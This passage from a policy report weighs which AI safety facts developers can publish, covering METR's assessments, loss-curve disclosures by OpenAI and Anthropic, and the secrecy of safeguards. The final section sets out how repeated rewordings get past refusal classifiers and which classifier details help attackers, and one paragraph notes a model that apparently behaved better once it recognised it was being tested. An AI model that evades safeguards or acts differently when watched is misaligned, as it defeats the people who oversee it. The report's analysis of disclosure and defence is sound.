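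METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. It had also agreed with the main conclusions of both sabotage reports. The models probably were low-risk, given how they performed, but a reviewer anxious to keep its access might have reached the same verdicts. A better test of METR's independence would be a case where it thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees.

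A legal right of access, like the one the SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators, would stop companies from shutting out an unwelcome assessor, but assessors would still depend to some extent on honest help from company staff. METR learned about the pressure on Claude's reasoning because Anthropic's staff looked into its question and reported an answer that made the company look worse.

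## Which safety facts can be published

Outside assessors see more than the public does, but they are few and depend on developers for access. If a developer publishes a fact, anyone can check it. Developers could publish most of the facts that matter for safety at little risk. They have good reason to withhold exact training settings, the questions in tests of dangerous knowledge, and raw reasoning in bulk, but they can usually publish less precise information about them.

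### A test in four parts

Four questions help decide which safety facts can be published: what outsiders could judge from the fact, how much it would help someone replicate the model, whether people can already get it from the API or an earlier document, and whether a less precise version would be enough.

Publishing a model's number of layers would help a rival very little, but a developer has no reason to do so because nobody can judge safety from that number. By contrast, every customer would want to know how often an agent deletes files it was told to leave alone, and that figure wouldn't help anyone train a model.

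Publishing a safety fact could help someone replicate a model or misuse one, so the table below counts both dangers. A list of weak spots in a filter, for example, is no use for building a model but could help someone misuse it.

| Fact | What outsiders can judge | Help with replication or misuse | Already available? | Less precise form | Verdict | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Abilities and risks | Shows rivals what is possible | Largely, after release | Ratings | Publish at release | Evidence |
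| Incident reports | Whether controls work | Little, after a fix | Rarely | Account without attack details | Publish after the fix | Judgement |
| Training faults | Whether reassuring signs can be trusted | Little | Rarely | Result without settings | Publish | Judgement |
| Compute ranges | Which laws apply | Little | Partly, from legal thresholds | A wider range | Publish | Evidence |
| Exact training settings | Almost nothing | Some saving of compute | Rarely | General approach | Withhold | Judgement |
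| Safeguard designs | Whether protection is adequate | May help people evade them | Partly, by probing | Outline and error rates | Publish the outline | Judgement |
| Dangerous test questions | Whether the test is any good | Could teach the material and spoil the test | Rarely | Number of questions, grading method | Withhold | Judgement |
| Raw reasoning | How the model reached its result | A lot in bulk, very little from one session | In summary | Excerpts | Publish excerpts | Evidence |

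The conclusion about raw reasoning is the best supported, because several experiments have measured how much more a student model learns from it. The evidence on test results and compute comes from past replications, in which rivals gained most from learning that a model worked and struggled most to get enough chips. Publishing a high score for an unreleased model can therefore help rivals, but once the model is on sale they can test it themselves.

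The evidence that publishing a model's exact settings would do harm is weak. Knowing all of GPT-3's settings would have saved an imitator only about 8 percent of the compute, and that estimate is from 2022. The case for withholding exact settings depends more on how little the public would gain from them than on the harm they would do.

Nobody has measured whether incident reports or accounts of training faults help rivals. Google's disclosure about its misapplied penalty is encouraging because it warned other developers and revealed almost nothing. But another fault might be harder to explain without describing the method behind it.

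### When a range is enough

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that many took far fewer and that the models below 10^26 include some of the company's most capable.

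The statement matters to lawmakers because 10^26 is the threshold in California's and New York's laws, even though it doesn't give the compute for any particular model. Those laws probably still cover Anthropic, since one model above the threshold is enough. But a new developer might build a model as capable as a leading Claude model without reaching the threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* also calls compute an increasingly unreliable guide to ability, though it says such rules still have advantages.

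Rivals with fewer chips learned from the same statement that a smaller training run may be enough to produce a leading model. Encouraging news like this has sped up replication before. But Anthropic adds that developers still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, so a single run may be cheap only for a company that has already paid for the research behind it.

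### Reporting on dangerous tests

A report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon shouldn't teach readers how to make one. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of excellent reporting. They were responding to reports that often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests.

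Developers can use STREAM as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to assess existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three reports that leading developers published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Any gaps therefore reflect what the developers chose to report without a standard to follow.

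Much of the information readers need about a safety test is harmless to publish, because it doesn't teach the subject being tested. Suppose a company reports that its model answered 75 percent of the questions in a virology test correctly. If the test had 60 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is less than 3. Readers also need to know whether the questions were multiple choice, since random guessing gets about 25 percent right when there are four options. And they need to know how well human experts did on the same test.

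A company could also publish the overall results of experiments with people. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10 of 50 succeeded without the model and 20 of 50 with it, the company could publish those numbers without saying what the steps were. Publishing the results for each step would be riskier, because it could show an attacker where the model's help was most reliable.

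That leaves the questions and answers themselves, which readers would need to see to judge whether the test measures anything dangerous. Several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* nevertheless argues for more public detail, because a wider range of experts could then suggest improvements. For example, a statistician with no security clearance might notice that the sample is too small, which an institute's weapons specialist could miss.

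### What perplexity tells a competitor

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Over a text of *n* tokens, the average is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p_i*,

where *p_i* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. *L* is the log-perplexity, or loss, and the perplexity is e^*L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

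*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on a model's loss. A company would not go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

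Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. The main objection is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four older OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of general ability:

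| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast over time as among the best open models (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75). A limit on perplexity might therefore at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed models, and companies under a limit would presumably work harder on whatever it didn't cover.

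Kaplan also argues that loss would be easy to manipulate, since a developer could make it look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a cap would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In an automated audit of four Claude models, the scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This is weak support for Kaplan's argument, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

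These objections to a limit are much weaker as objections to publication. Readers can compare a measure that misses reinforcement learning with one that includes it, as Kaplan did. Companies also have less reason to distort a number before any rule depends on it.

Pachocki admits that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Competitors can also learn something from the curve about how OpenAI got there. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period must have come almost entirely from the later stages of training. Pretraining then began to improve quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year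 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A rival couldn't have got these numbers from the API, which gives access only to finished models. But the curve doesn't show what OpenAI changed. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. That version would be much more valuable to a rival, because it would show how much improvement OpenAI gets from each unit of compute. It would add less for someone who wants to know how fast models are improving. OpenAI could publish the graph by date and keep the compute figures private.

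Making the figures less precise wouldn't help much. Mowshowitz thinks the relative path within one company's models matters most at first, so a company could publish only the changes, but rivals would still see the acceleration. The absolute values are easy to misread because loss depends on the test text and the tokenizer. Anthropic's values, which run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, can't be compared with OpenAI's, which are all much higher. OpenAI's own curve may not be entirely consistent either, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the test text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

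Anthropic's most useful disclosure concerned models it hadn't released. It listed three, from August, September and November 2026, and said that the one with the lowest loss, 0.225, was the strongest it was using internally. That model scored 186.3 on the ability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The public rarely learns how far a company's internal models are ahead of its products, and the worst risks may come from internal use. Publishing these scores lets rivals see how far behind they are without showing them how to catch up.

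Two fierce competitors have now decided that publishing is worth this drawback. Their decision is decent evidence that the drawback is tolerable, although each company probably also benefited from showing that it was improving fast.

### Harmless facts that add up

National-security officials worry about what an adversary can assemble from many small disclosures, a concern they call the mosaic theory. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it let the agency withhold details that could help identify its sources. On this view, a developer should ask what a capable state could learn by combining a fact with everything else it knows.

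Readers of the published curves already do this as a hobby. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) combines OpenAI's loss figures with a public remark by Brockman that a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, had brought together two years of research. Many observers also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in those two years. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but a rival might find the explanation useful.

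Removing names may not prevent such guesses. METR's November report on Anthropic charted ability scores for models, some identified only by labels such as "Model 2". dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of these had the same dates as public models and inferred that they were different versions of the same pretrained models. dprkay also guessed that another belonged to Anthropic's Mythos family, based on its timing and high score.

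The mosaic theory can justify withholding everything, because any fact might complete a harmful combination. It is more useful when someone specifies which facts combine and what an adversary could do with them. A rival might use gw's reconstruction to plan its own research, but would not learn from it how to fix a failing training run.

Developers usually weigh such facts one at a time against their competitive position. Pachocki wrote that the concern about competitors was real but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed it. Anthropic took a stricter view when it removed evidence from METR's report because the evidence could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode strongly suspects that the full report contained perplexity figures for Claude models. If he is right, Anthropic withheld this kind of information in November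 and published it in December, after a competitor had done so.

Transparency advocates want publication to be the default. Ajeya Cotra of METR was glad that OpenAI had released its figures and hoped other companies would follow. Mowshowitz called on every leading developer to release theirs, and said that if Anthropic thought the measure was poor, it should explain why. That puts the burden of proof on the company, which seems right for facts about risk, because outsiders can't argue for the release of something they don't know exists. It makes less sense for training recipes, because the public would gain little from their publication.

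### Should safeguards be secret?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to stay secret, since its users can easily change it. Engineers now apply this principle to computer security in general, and transparency advocates see it as a reason to publish the design of AI safeguards too. A safeguard that fails as soon as people know how it works offers little protection, and friendly experts who can study the design may find its faults before attackers do.

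Classifiers that block dangerous requests have no equivalent of a modern cipher's secret key, which can have 2^128 possible values, far too many to try. They make mistakes on ordinary-looking text, and an attacker can see whether each attempt worked. If a classifier lets through one in 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden request, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, even without knowing anything about the classifier's design.

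Secrecy helps more when attempts are limited. If the company closes an account after 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 1 percent. If knowing the design lets the attacker choose better rewordings, so that one in 1,000 gets through, that chance rises to nearly 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why developers who accept Kerckhoffs's principle may still want to withhold details, since secrecy can't make a weak classifier strong but can give them time to notice an attacker.

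Some details would help an attacker much more than others. Hiding a classifier's existence achieves little, because anyone whose request is blocked learns that it exists. But an attacker who had the classifier's weights could practise on a private copy without risking an account ban. The weights, the exact threshold for blocking a request and the training examples are the details that most need to stay secret, and replacing them after a leak would take far longer than changing a password.

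In early 2025, Anthropic published the general design of its Constitutional Classifiers and invited the public to break them. It had trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge. Anthropic learned of the weaknesses from people it had invited, which is much better than learning of them from an attack. Since it didn't run the same challenge with a secret design, nobody knows how much the published description helped the four people who passed.

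From a national-security point of view, the likely attacker is a patient, well-funded state that may steal the design even if the company doesn't publish it. The company therefore has reason to build safeguards that still work once exposed, but also to avoid making the attacker's work easier by publishing the design. Similarly, the American agencies have publicly suggested altering answers to suspected distillers, but a company that does this has to keep secret which answers it has altered.

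A developer can likewise publish what kinds of safeguard it uses, which subjects they cover, how often the safeguards stopped attacks in tests and how often they block harmless requests. It should also say how many attempts the testers had, since a success rate means little without that number. Assessors can inspect the weights, thresholds and unfixed weaknesses.

Once the company has fixed a weakness, it can usually describe the weakness too, as software makers do. The exception is a weakness that other companies' models share. OpenAI says this is true of the one that distillers exploited in July. A full description could expose those other models even after OpenAI had protected its own.
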